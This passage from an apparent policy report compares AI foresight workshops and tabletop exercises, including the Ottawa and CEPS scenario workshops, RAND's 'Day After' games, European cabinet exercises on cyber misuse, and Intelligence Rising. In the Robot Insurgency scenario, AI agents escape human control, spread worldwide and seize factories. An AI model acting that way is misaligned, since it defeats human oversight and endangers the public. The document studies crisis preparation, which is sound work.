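In the US group, some participants thought that a superintelligence might solve all the world's problems. Others replied that many problems persist because of a lack of political will, which a superintelligence would not supply. The group also discussed the risk that the nation controlling the superintelligence might attack its adversaries, suffer a military coup, or pretend to destroy the system and continue in secret. The proposals even included sanctions on whoever controlled the superintelligence, which in this scenario was the United States or an American company.

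The China group found no benefits. Some members called the scenario the worst thing that could possibly happen, and some said it would mean the end of the world. They explained that China was authoritarian and had very different values, while the US was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that alliance, some answered that Canada should hope to be on the Americans' good side.

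A Canadian official may have good reasons to fear a Chinese superintelligence more than an American one, since Canada and the United States share defences and intelligence. The group's failure to identify any benefits is harder to justify. It mentioned Chinese health breakthroughs as a possible sign that China had secretly built a superintelligence, but did not count them as a benefit to anyone.

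People in a group drawn from one country are likely to share such assumptions, and no one has to defend them to people from the country under discussion. A group in Beijing might make the same mistake about the US. This could affect policy considerably. The China group mostly looked for ways to put pressure on Beijing or to detect a Chinese system early, while the US group thought more about new international institutions and agreements made before anyone has a superintelligence. A government that planned on this basis would prepare to put pressure on China and to build institutions for the US, although it might need both approaches for each country.

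The contrast is still weak evidence of national bias. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't say how large the groups were or how the organisers assigned people to them. If all seven groups met at once, each had about four members, and one forceful person could have steered the discussion. Suppose six of the 30 participants would have dismissed any talk of benefits, whichever country was in control. If the organisers drew two groups of four at random, the US group would contain none of these six about 39% of the time, and neither group would contain any about 13% of the time. That leaves a 26% chance that the China group would have at least one such person and the US group none, so the Ottawa pattern could arise fairly easily even if nobody cared which country was in control.

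The groups may also have had different facilitators and note-takers, and the published summary attributes the strongest statements only to "some" participants. In a better test, every group would get both versions, half starting with the US version and half with the China version. Each participant would write down the benefits and dangers before anyone spoke. Organisers could then repeat the test in other countries with the same text.

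### From the plenary to the published report

In the closing session, participants asked for international monitoring of AI capabilities, with measurable milestones and agreed responses. One participant said that nuclear deterrence works only if the two sides talk to each other. Another said that the riskiest scenarios were those where the fewest actors controlled superintelligence. The published summary of the discussions included distributed control among its main conclusions.

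However, the choice of scenarios made this conclusion hard to avoid. The background paper defined "multiple actors" as, for example, ten or more leading companies, but the most any group discussed was five companies with a superintelligence each. Participants could see the dangers of concentration, but no scenario showed the dangers of very wide access, such as a terrorist group obtaining one of the systems.

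The organisers sent participants a draft and invited comments so they could correct any misreading of what they had said. The published version includes the usual warning that it does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. It appeared in 2026 and cites sources from as late as February of that year, eleven months after the workshop. Its scenarios compare 2030 with 2026, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota evidently updated them after the event. This keeps the report current, but readers can't tell exactly what the participants saw. They also can't see the comments on the draft, where any disagreement would be most visible.

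### The CEPS exercise

CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, gave its participants more of the work of building the scenarios. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, describe a two-day workshop on Europe's innovation and labour markets in 2045. It had 21 expert participants, six of them from CEPS itself, and went as follows:

1. Before the workshop, CEPS researchers drew two grids. One combined coordinated or fragmented global governance with research led by markets or by governments. The other combined accelerating or levelling-off AI progress with AI that replaces workers or assists them. Each grid gave four outline scenarios.
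2. On the first day, one group worked on each grid. Participants added detail by writing newspaper headlines from 2045.
3. The groups then checked each other's scenarios. They put blue dots on points that followed logically and red dots on apparent mistakes, discussed the contradictions and revised their own work.
4. Participants voted on which scenarios from the two grids were most likely to occur together.
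5. After the first day, the organisers used the votes to put together two complete futures.
6. On the second day, mixed groups worked back from these futures to find policies for the European Union.

The other group's review changed the scenario with coordinated governance and market-led research. Participants had first imagined weak governments and standards written by technology companies. After the reviewers challenged this, the participants added a version in which coordination strengthens governments and lets them enforce the rules. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe no similar review in Ottawa, where a second group might have asked the China group about those health breakthroughs.

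In the vote, most participants associated market-led research with accelerating progress and AI that replaces workers, and government-led research with slower progress and AI that assists workers. A minority objected that governments could also achieve rapid progress if they pooled their resources.

The organisers themselves decided how global governance would fit in. They paired coordinated governance with the fast, disruptive future and fragmented governance with the slower one, because the more obvious reverse pairing would have made one future all bad and the other all good. One group therefore had global standards along with mass job losses, while the other had a divided world with slow progress and strong social cohesion.

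These futures probably led to a better discussion than a simple contrast between good and bad would have. But nobody worked back from a future with rapid progress and fragmented governance, where countries would most need an agreement and find it hardest to reach. The omission is understandable because CEPS was studying Europe's competitiveness. It also shows how much organisers can change a workshop with a single decision between two of its days.

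Aires Gomes and colleagues call the second day backcasting, although the participants had not chosen either future as a goal. They found it difficult to devise policies that would help the EU under conditions they might dislike. For the fast future, they proposed uniform EU-wide rules and a universal basic income, but doubted that democracies could redistribute wealth quickly enough. For the slow future, they wanted public computing centres and government contracts for small AI companies.

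CEPS picked the four factors for its grids first, then invited experts on them. This is efficient, but it makes it less likely that anyone in the room will specialise in a factor the organisers missed. Here, the participants came to regard population change as pivotal in all four labour scenarios, though it was on neither grid.

A participant's remark can also gain authority when it is repeated later as a conclusion. Aires Gomes and colleagues quote one participant as saying that the future is a design problem and not a prediction problem. *Through the silicon crystal ball* (Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller, 2026), a short summary by two members of the team, ends with nearly the same statement as its own conclusion, without mentioning a participant. The two writers may well agree with it, but a reader of the summary cannot know that it started as one person's opinion.

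### The Paris workshop on biological risks

The Ottawa workshop served one country and the CEPS workshop one bloc. On 11 February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held a more international meeting alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, about 25 experts from governments, industry and research institutions discussed how AI could help people make biological weapons. They filled in questionnaires beforehand. The day had three sessions, on risk thresholds and ways to reduce the risks, on research, and on cooperation between organisations.

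The participants advised governments to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators, but one of their eight proposals was to use scenario planning to improve preparedness. These recommendations are compatible if scenarios come first and help people decide what to measure. An expert on biological weapons may already know which laboratory skills to test an AI system for, while officials considering the whole future of AI still have to work out which changes matter.

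The narrow topic probably also made it easier for people from different countries to agree, because they could discuss concrete measures, such as controls on access to AI tools, without first settling who should lead in AI. The Ottawa participants also asked for measurable indicators linked to responses, so two quite different groups reached a similar conclusion within seven weeks. But both groups consisted largely of specialists from wealthy countries, who may read the same research and attend the same conferences.

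### Who is missing

*Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the Paris participants as coming from "advanced industrial economies". Most of the world's population lives elsewhere. An engineered disease could spread to any country, and those with weak health systems would have the most trouble containing it. Their governments may accept more risk from AI in return for better medicine, or less because they could not cope with an outbreak. If these governments are not represented, participants have to guess which they would prefer.

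No Chinese officials took part in Ottawa because Canadian intelligence officers cannot discuss their country's weaknesses in front of a rival. A national workshop is a sensible way to prepare a national position, but its results are a poor guide to what several countries could agree on. The China group could say what Canada feared, but not what China would want in return for accepting limits.

The people AI will affect are often missing too. Participants in Ottawa came from government, academia and business, and expected severe job losses in some scenarios. Participants in the CEPS workshop thought stronger trade unions were necessary to protect the quality of work. The published list of participants includes LinkedIn, the consultancy KPMG and an employment agency federation, but no trade union. CEPS identifies three anonymous participants only by their fields, which are education, technology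 and the public sector.

Funding can also affect who chooses the questions. CEPS's project page, *European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*, lists the Google Foundation, apparently as the funder. One question at the workshop was whether markets or governments should lead AI research, in which Google has a large stake. There is no sign that Google influenced the answers. Still, a government receiving the results would want to know who paid for them, and organisers of an international workshop could share the costs among several countries.

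### Status and language in the room

People invited to a workshop do not all have the same influence. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #78 Shaping the Future with Multistakeholder Foresight* (2025) records a session at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting, about a German government project on the future of the internet. Gbenga Sesan, who heads the African digital rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, remarks that participants in such discussions are not equal. Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications says she wants large technology companies to pay fair taxes so that poorer countries can build their networks, but finds this almost impossible to say in many mixed meetings because people don't want to offend the private sector.

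The facilitator also matters. Esterhuysen took part in a scenario exercise in South Africa in the late 1990s, shortly after the end of apartheid. She thought she already knew what the country had to do, found the method too abstract, and was even more frustrated that the facilitator came from the United States. She enjoyed being interviewed for the German project much more, which she thought was partly because the interviewer was skilled and partly because she was older.

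Differences between professions can matter as much as those between countries. One Ottawa participant noticed that technologists felt guilty about the dangers of AI, while intelligence officers simply dealt with them. Someone who feels responsible for a technology may propose different remedies from someone who sees it as another threat to manage. If the organisers put all the technologists in one group, they may mistake the profession's outlook for a feature of the scenario.

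The Chatham House Rule only partly protects officials who speak candidly, because their superiors and colleagues may be in the room. A junior diplomat who questions her government's policy in front of them takes much the same risk with or without the rule.

A workshop in English gives native speakers an advantage, because they can interrupt, joke and change their argument quickly. Translation slows the discussion and may hide disagreements. For example, the German word *Sicherheit* and the Chinese *anquan* can each mean safety or security, so two delegations might endorse "AI safety" when one means preventing accidents and the other means protecting against foreign attack. Organisers can reduce this problem by writing a short definition of each important term in every working language and asking the delegations to apply it to an example.

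### Remedies and their costs

Organisers can hold the same workshop separately in several regions, each with a local facilitator and in the local language, and then combine the results. Participants can speak more freely when no one from a rival country is present, and organisers can see whether a conclusion such as the one about China differs between regions.

The German project was a modest version of this. All 15 members of its task force came from Germany, so the researcher who led the drafting interviewed specialists from other parts of the world, including Esterhuysen and Sesan. Esterhuysen would have preferred to join a group at some point, because people in a group react to one another. The interviews also served mainly to test and extend scenarios the Germans had already drafted, and correcting a draft is easier than replacing its basic assumptions.

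Full regional rounds would avoid this if each region wrote its own scenarios, but then the results would be hard to compare. If all the regions used the same scenarios, somebody would first have to write them. Several rounds also cost more and take longer, and participants in each region may become attached to their conclusions before they meet those from other regions.

**Anonymous input.** The Paris organisers collected views by questionnaire before the workshop. At CEPS, participants thought about the links between scenarios on their own before discussing them in pairs and small groups, and the moderators then counted the votes without further debate. Such steps make it harder for the first or most senior speaker to sway others, especially if people answer in writing without their names. However, nobody can ask an anonymous participant to explain an answer or reveal an interest in it.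 Among 25 specialists, colleagues may also recognise who wrote an answer from its argument. If organisers publish the spread of answers, readers can at least tell whether "some participants" means two people or twelve.

**Scenario writing by the public.** In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked residents of EU countries to write short stories about how generative AI might harm the news within five years. They collected 156 stories, in equal numbers from news consumers, technology developers, and people who had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing. Each participant received £11, so the basic payments totalled about £1,700, less than many workshops would spend on travel. Participants could write in their own language, and the researchers used a translation program.

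The groups had different concerns. Developers proposed technical solutions far more often than the other groups. When the researchers asked whether a duty to label AI-generated content would help, 29% of the writers and journalists (11 people) thought it would have no effect, compared with 18% of developers (seven people) and 15% of news consumers (five people). These numbers are too small to measure public opinion, but they are a reason to ask more people. Participants also had ideas that the researchers had not seen in the debate on the EU's AI law, such as giving only vetted people access to generative AI.

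The method has its own problems. Kieslich and colleagues discarded 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that they suspected a language model had written, which left 119. They had blocked pasting and looked for signs such as very short writing times, but language models have improved a lot since 2023, so a repeat of the study would need stronger checks. Only fluent English speakers could take part. About 89% of the final participants were white and 71% had a university degree. Few of the poorest or oldest residents are likely to sign up for paid online surveys. Participants also wrote alone, so nobody had to answer objections from people with different interests.

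Officials need proposals for action as well as stories. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) therefore gave members of the public scenarios about ten kinds of harm and asked who should do what to prevent each one. The participants made roughly 480 proposals, which the researchers merged and trimmed to 228. A second group rated how much they agreed with the proposals and how urgent they found them. A language model then turned the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers.

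This gives officials something they can use, and the second survey prevents the researchers from choosing only the ideas they like. But experts still controlled much of the process. One member of the team replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms with others that seemed easier to regulate, and the team removed proposals that governments could not turn into policy, such as asking families to help relatives addicted to AI-generated content. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, which were set in the United States. To use the method for an international agreement, organisers would need to write new scenarios for each country and let people there help choose the harms.

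## Playing out a crisis in several capitals

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play in which participants respond to a simulated crisis that unfolds in turns. In each turn they have to recommend a course of action, usually with less information than they would like. The participants in Ottawa, by contrast, could discuss a future for hours without deciding what to do about it.

### Roles, turns and decisions

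RAND runs many of its AI exercises in a format called "the Day After". Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe how it works. Between ten and 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, they played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each player represented the interests of an office, such as the Treasury, without having to imitate the person who holds it. The exercise has four steps:

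1. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players ask questions about the facts.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences, and the players agree on what to recommend.
3. A second briefing moves the story forward, usually for the worse, and the players decide again.
4. The players look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also work backwards to find out what could have prevented the crisis.

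The players assume that the world is as it is today unless the scenario specifies a change, so they can draw on what they know about existing agencies, laws and alliances. They could hardly do this in a workshop about 2045. The roles also make players think about matters outside their own field. For example, a career missile specialist who plays the treasury secretary has to worry about bank runs.

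In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The players recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

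A scenario workshop could treat each of these explanations as a separate scenario with its own sensible policy, but the players in this exercise have to act before they know which scenario they are in. One week later in game time, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking over factories. A government that had begun moving its navy towards Taiwan would then have to ask Beijing for help.

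The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

### The same crisis in three countries

RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with one session in each country (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. The organisers based the crisis on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of advanced AI written for governments.

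In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional and highly capable AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had funded the model's developer and publicly supported it. A cabinet that acted against the company would have to admit that its oversight had failed, and it would damage a business it regarded as a strategic asset. The cabinet also had no reliable way to test the model, so it depended on the developer's own risk assessments, which were voluntary and possibly biased.

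The cabinet had some leverage over FlowGPT because it could put pressure on the company behind it. It lost this leverage in the second turn, when a competitor released an equally capable model with openly published weights and few safeguards. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own computers, and no company can cut them off. Even if the cabinet had dealt with FlowGPT perfectly, the criminals could have switched to the other model.

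Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated all three sessions, though they list seven:

| Issue | What the officials had to work out |
|---|---|
| Crisis threshold | When do cyberattacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis? |
| National champion | Should the government act against a company it has funded and promoted? |
| Risk assessment | How strict should it be when it cannot evaluate the model independently? |
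| Open weights | How can it limit the misuse of a model that is hard to monitor or safeguard? |
| Critical infrastructure | Should it restrict access to the model, simulate attacks on vulnerable systems, or do something else? |
| Lasting reform | How can it use the attention and money that a crisis brings to prepare for the next one? |
| Allies | Who should receive intelligence about the attacks? |

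The question about allies was whether to share threat intelligence only within small networks of trusted countries or broadly, even with potential adversaries. Such intelligence can include the flaws that attackers exploit and the signs by which a victim can recognise an attack. A small circle lowers the risk that the attackers find out what the defenders know, or that a rival learns how an intelligence service obtained the information. But criminals can work through computers in many countries, and a government outside the circle can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. The better choice probably depends on how quickly defenders can repair a flaw. A rival gains little from a warning about a flaw that can be repaired in an hour, but if hospitals need six months to replace their software, the rival has six months to use the flaw.

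The officials also wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds before a crisis. Without agreed thresholds, the groups debated what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. This recommendation has better support than most that come from workshops, because it draws on what the officials did as well as what they wanted. The exercises did not settle the harder question of where to set the thresholds.

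Several other proposals came from similar difficulties during the sessions. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they could not decide which to protect first. The officials asked for systematic reviews of cyberdefences and for independent experts who could evaluate AI models. They also suggested using public funding and government contracts to make developers share more information. When they discussed what to tell the public, they found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence.

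### What the separate rooms leave out

A common script lets organisers compare the sessions. If each country had written its own crisis, a difference between the French and German responses might have come from the different stories. Because all three groups started with the same facts, a difficulty they all had is less likely to be peculiar to one country's ministries.

Three sessions are still very few. If any group of officials had an even chance of getting stuck on a certain question, all three groups would get stuck on it one time in eight by chance. Differences between the countries are even harder to interpret, because organisers who hold one session in France cannot separate French habits from those of the 15 to 20 people who came. To tell them apart, they would have to repeat the exercise several times in each country.

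The larger limitation is that nobody in the three rooms negotiated with another government. Shamir and colleagues conclude that countries need multilateral arrangements they can activate quickly, because negotiations were too slow during the crisis. This is plausible, but everyone played a member of the same cabinet, so the slow negotiations were part of the scenario or something the officials expected from experience.

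Playing the scenario in separate rooms can make governments seem closer to agreement than they are. Suppose all three cabinets decide to restrict access to a dangerous model if the other two do the same. An analyst comparing their notes would conclude that they agree. But in a real crisis, each might wait for the others to act first, leaving the model online.

All three cabinets also played the same role, that of a state that had supported FlowGPT's developer. In reality, a developer usually has one home country, while the victims may live anywhere. None of the groups had to ask a neighbour to act against a company that neighbour favoured, or answer such a request. This might be the most difficult conversation of the crisis, and the governments would have opposite interests.

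Exercises with several countries can reveal some of the gaps in coordination between them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), an American think tank, describes a NATO exercise with simultaneous cyber, physical and information attacks. Some participants were in Poland and others joined from their home countries. The teams had trouble synchronising their responses across time zones, a problem that an exercise in a single room in one capital would not have revealed. They fell short of the coordination that a real crisis would require, and one observer said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

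Organisers can also mix countries within a group. In September 2025, 13 people from government and industry met in London for a four-hour exercise on whether allies could use each other's cloud computing systems in a crisis. According to RUSI's *Cloud Interoperability Between Allies During Crisis*, the organisers gave each person a country to represent, with its own priorities, and put every country in every group. The groups then had to make their systems work together. This produces real bargaining, but the participants have only just learned their country's priorities. Microsoft, which sells cloud services, paid for the exercise.

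The European exercises would work better if organisers kept the three national rooms but connected them. FlowGPT could be a French product in one run, a German one in the next and a Dutch one in the third. Before each turn ended, every cabinet would have to send the other two a request or an offer. Officials could still speak their own language and use their knowledge of their own institutions, and they would find out whether their neighbours accepted.

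### RAND's American games

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Four of its reports cover 46 of these simulations: four runs of Robot Insurgency, six of a scenario called Two Moonshots, ten about an AI-generated virus, and 26 about the economy and society.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the game most relevant to relations between the United States and China. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company that has crossed a performance threshold it claims represents AGI asks for direct government support.

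The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended slowing China down or speeding up American progress. Others worried more about the safety of the technology and would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

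This matters for any agreement that uses the word "AGI". One official may think of it as software that can do most office jobs, and another as a system that will soon design weapons nobody can defend against. They could accept the same test result and the same company statement and still disagree about whether there is an emergency. Two governments that promised to consult each other "when AGI is near" might decide years apart that the time had come. A list of specific abilities would reduce this problem, but governments could still disagree about how much of an advantage those abilities bring.

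*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which someone accidentally releases a virus created with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The exercises had 119 participants, about 12 in each, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. Again, the advice followed from a few judgements, and the players disagreed about some of them, such as whether AI merely makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

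The largest group of games took place between April 2025 and May 2026, with participants from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 26 games. In nearly every one, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could cope with. This shows that people from different professions share the fear, but it is not evidence that the job losses will happen, because RAND designed the games around severe economic disruption.

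Running an exercise several times helps separate a general difficulty from the peculiarities of one group. The four Robot Insurgency exercises had 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, only one of the 12 players had government experience, while in another all 11 did. Every group still argued about who was behind the attack and asked whether the government could shut down the affected machines, but only two of the four raised the public's reaction.

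RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible if the aim is a good conversation, but it makes the runs harder to compare.

As in Ottawa, nobody represented China in the Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots games, so the players who wanted China's rapid help against a rogue AI never had to ask anyone for it.

### Intelligence Rising

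In an earlier game, Intelligence Rising, rival teams in the same room play the United States, China and large technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form role-play, and its designers gave it firmer rules over the next two years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

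Some patterns came up repeatedly. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. The companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Theft of a rival's model weights or technical secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. A losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

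Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it on companies, by nationalising them or forming partnerships with them. Even teams that had agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

Over the four years, the facilitators became more worried that a race could lead to war between the great powers. They also came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states before anyone has the decisive technology. They found it easier to accept that China might win the race if such an agreement were in place.

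This is a more specific idea about coordination than most workshops produce, and it addresses the reason the losing side goes to war. Its main weakness is that it would be hard to enforce, because a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise, and the others would know this when they signed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that such agreements face many other challenges and that researchers have hardly studied them.

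The evidence is also weaker than 43 games might suggest, because the published lessons come from the game's three lead facilitators, who co-wrote the paper. An independent expert used a structured process to draw out those lessons, which is better than relying on informal recollection. But the facilitators mostly say that things happened "often" or "generally", without counting the games. People remember a game that ended in nuclear war more easily than one that ended in a dull compromise. Running more games would not correct a mistaken impression that all three facilitators share.

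The players may also behave differently from real Chinese and American officials. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. Playing the leader of a foreign country with a different political system must be harder still. The facilitators found that China was generally more consistent and rational than the United States in its efforts to reduce the risks, but this may only reflect how the players imagined China.

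### Does the script decide the lesson?

A crisis script limits the discussion just as a set of scenarios does. All three European groups discussed how to treat a national champion and how to stop the misuse of open weights, but the organisers had put a state-backed company in the first turn and an open-weight model in the second. The debate over the crisis threshold is more informative, because the script left the officials free to agree at once that they had a national emergency.

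In RAND's format, the organisers also write the second turn in advance. However well the Robot Insurgency players respond to the first attack, the AI agents go on to spread around the world. The players are therefore likely to conclude that they lacked the means to stop the spread. The researchers then look for the capabilities and response plans that the players wanted. An exercise like this will nearly always produce a list of things the government should develop, and is much less likely to lead anyone to conclude that existing arrangements are good enough or that the money would be better spent on something else.

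*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) makes a broader objection to catastrophe exercises. In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the day after a major AI disaster, which they expected within six to twelve months. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and were hurrying to educate members of Congress. Lawson compares this with thirty years of American debate about cybersecurity. In Lawson's account, the people who present such scenarios treat a catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and expect politicians in Washington to act only after the disaster, unless the scenario frightens them enough to act sooner. News organisations then report the exercise as evidence of the threat.

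In 1983, 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan had seen it beforehand and wrote in his diary that it helped to change his views on such a war. In the early 1990s, RAND used the name "the Day After" for a planning method. In the scenario of a RAND study published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

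Lawson's main question is who benefits from an exercise. A company can use one as sophisticated marketing aimed at Congress. If politicians come to believe that a disaster is near, they may adopt the policy the company prefers. Lawson adds that such appeals to fear often backfire and help nobody.

The example of Iran is weaker evidence against exercises than it first appears. An exercise is meant to test a response, so, like a fire drill, it hasn't failed if the emergency never happens. Iran's cyberattacks may also have achieved little partly because the United States had improved its defences in the meantime. But defenders of exercises should use this argument carefully, because if a disaster proves that the warning was right and the absence of one proves that the preparations worked, no event could count against an exercise.

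Lawson also accepts that governments should make contingency plans for an uncertain future, and notes that political scientists have been trying to make war games more systematic. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who runs an exercise and what they do with it. A closed session in which officials discover they cannot agree on what counts as a crisis is different from a company's presentation to Congress. Still, public bodies and research institutes have interests too. The UK's AI Security Institute exists because the government takes these risks seriously, and several philanthropic donors to RAND's AGI research have long supported work on dangers from AI. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

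The script also constrains players' conclusions less than the objection implies. The players in Two Moonshots received the same briefings, but some recommended a race and others recommended an understanding with China. A script most strongly influences which topics people discuss, such as AGI, and how urgent everything seems.

AI-assisted cyberattacks are also a real threat. According to *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026), hackers who reportedly used advanced AI tools attacked several large South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people. This justifies preparing for such attacks, but it is far less severe than the collapse of power and water supplies, and an exercise about stolen bank data would probably lead to different priorities.

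Organisers could test how much the results depend on the script by also running a less dramatic version. In Robot Insurgency, one group would play the current scenario, in which the AI agents spread. Another group would learn after a week that a software fault had caused the accidents and that there was no attacker. If both groups still asked for a faster way to identify the source, the recommendation would not depend on a catastrophe. The second version would also show the harm overreacting could do, for example if the players had already begun to mobilise against China. Ideally, the players' decisions in the first turn would also change what happened in the second.

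### The G7's planned exercises

The finance ministries and central banks of the G7 countries have held some joint crisis exercises. In April 2024, 23 financial authorities responded to a simulated cyberattack on financial institutions in all seven countries, according to Counter Terror Business' *G7 Cyber Expert Group carries out cross-border coordination exercise*. They held another exercise on 18 May 2026 to test improvements they had identified in earlier ones. The G7 Cyber Expert Group has also adopted a long-term strategy for holding such exercises more often and more consistently, the U.S. Treasury (2026) announced.

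These exercises concerned cyberattacks in general. In June 2026, the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to examine the opportunities and risks of AI in the financial sector, as MLex reported in *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). The ministers and governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told journalists that they had approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models.

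Colliander, citing Reuters, reports that the authorities will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks, test how they can respond, and use the results to check existing procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Private banks may take part in some of the scenarios. If the manuals do change, the choice of scenarios will affect which crises they prepare officials for. Officials who rehearse only a sudden attack on payment systems may write a manual that is of little use when thieves quietly copy customer data for months.

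In its official statement, the French presidency of the G7 was more cautious than Katayama. It wrote only that the ministers had discussed how the most advanced AI models affect cyber risks in finance and how to strengthen their collective preparedness, according to *G7*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The agency took this as partial confirmation of the exercises.

In a joint exercise, one authority could ask another for help and be refused, a possibility the three European sessions lacked. But all the G7 members are allies or close partners, so they still could not learn how a potential adversary would respond to an offer to share intelligence. EconoTimes reported in *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) that officials had not announced a date as of 17 October. By early December, there still seemed to be no public report of a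 date or a completed exercise.

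## What scenarios do to participants' judgement

Advocates of scenario workshops expect them to change how participants think, whatever happens to the written proposals. They expect people who have imagined several futures to be less sure of any single forecast, to consider more events and policies, and to depend less on how a choice is worded. But a vivid, detailed story can seem more probable than it is. An official who spends a day on a scenario in which a rogue AI system escapes may come away better prepared for such an escape, or just more convinced that it will happen.

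Researchers have tested these effects since at least the 1980s, mostly on students and with tasks unrelated to AI. Their results conflict, especially on overconfidence.

### Why detailed stories seem probable

Two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) gives an example from security policy. People might think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, although the second includes the first.

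Every event an author adds to a scenario lowers its probability. If a story has five events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Yet the coherence that organisers want in a scenario may make readers find the long version more convincing than a bare statement of the outcome, because each event explains the next.

A related mistake is the unpacking effect. When people judge the parts of a possibility separately, the parts often add up to more than the probability they gave the whole. Suppose an official considers the four futures formed by the pace of AI progress and cooperation between governments. Exactly one of them will happen, so the probabilities should total 100%. She writes down her estimates before a workshop and again after discussing each future in detail:

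| Future | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, common rules | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| Fast progress, separate rules | 40% | 45% | 32% |
| Slow progress, common rules | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Slow progress, separate rules | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **140%** | **100%** |

A total of 140% shows that at least one of her estimates is too high, but not which one. She can remove the contradiction by dividing each number by 1.4. Her estimate of the chance that governments will agree on common rules will still have risen from 20% to 39%, although she has received no news about any government. The higher figure could be closer to the truth if she had overlooked several ways in which governments might come to agree.

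### Tetlock's experts

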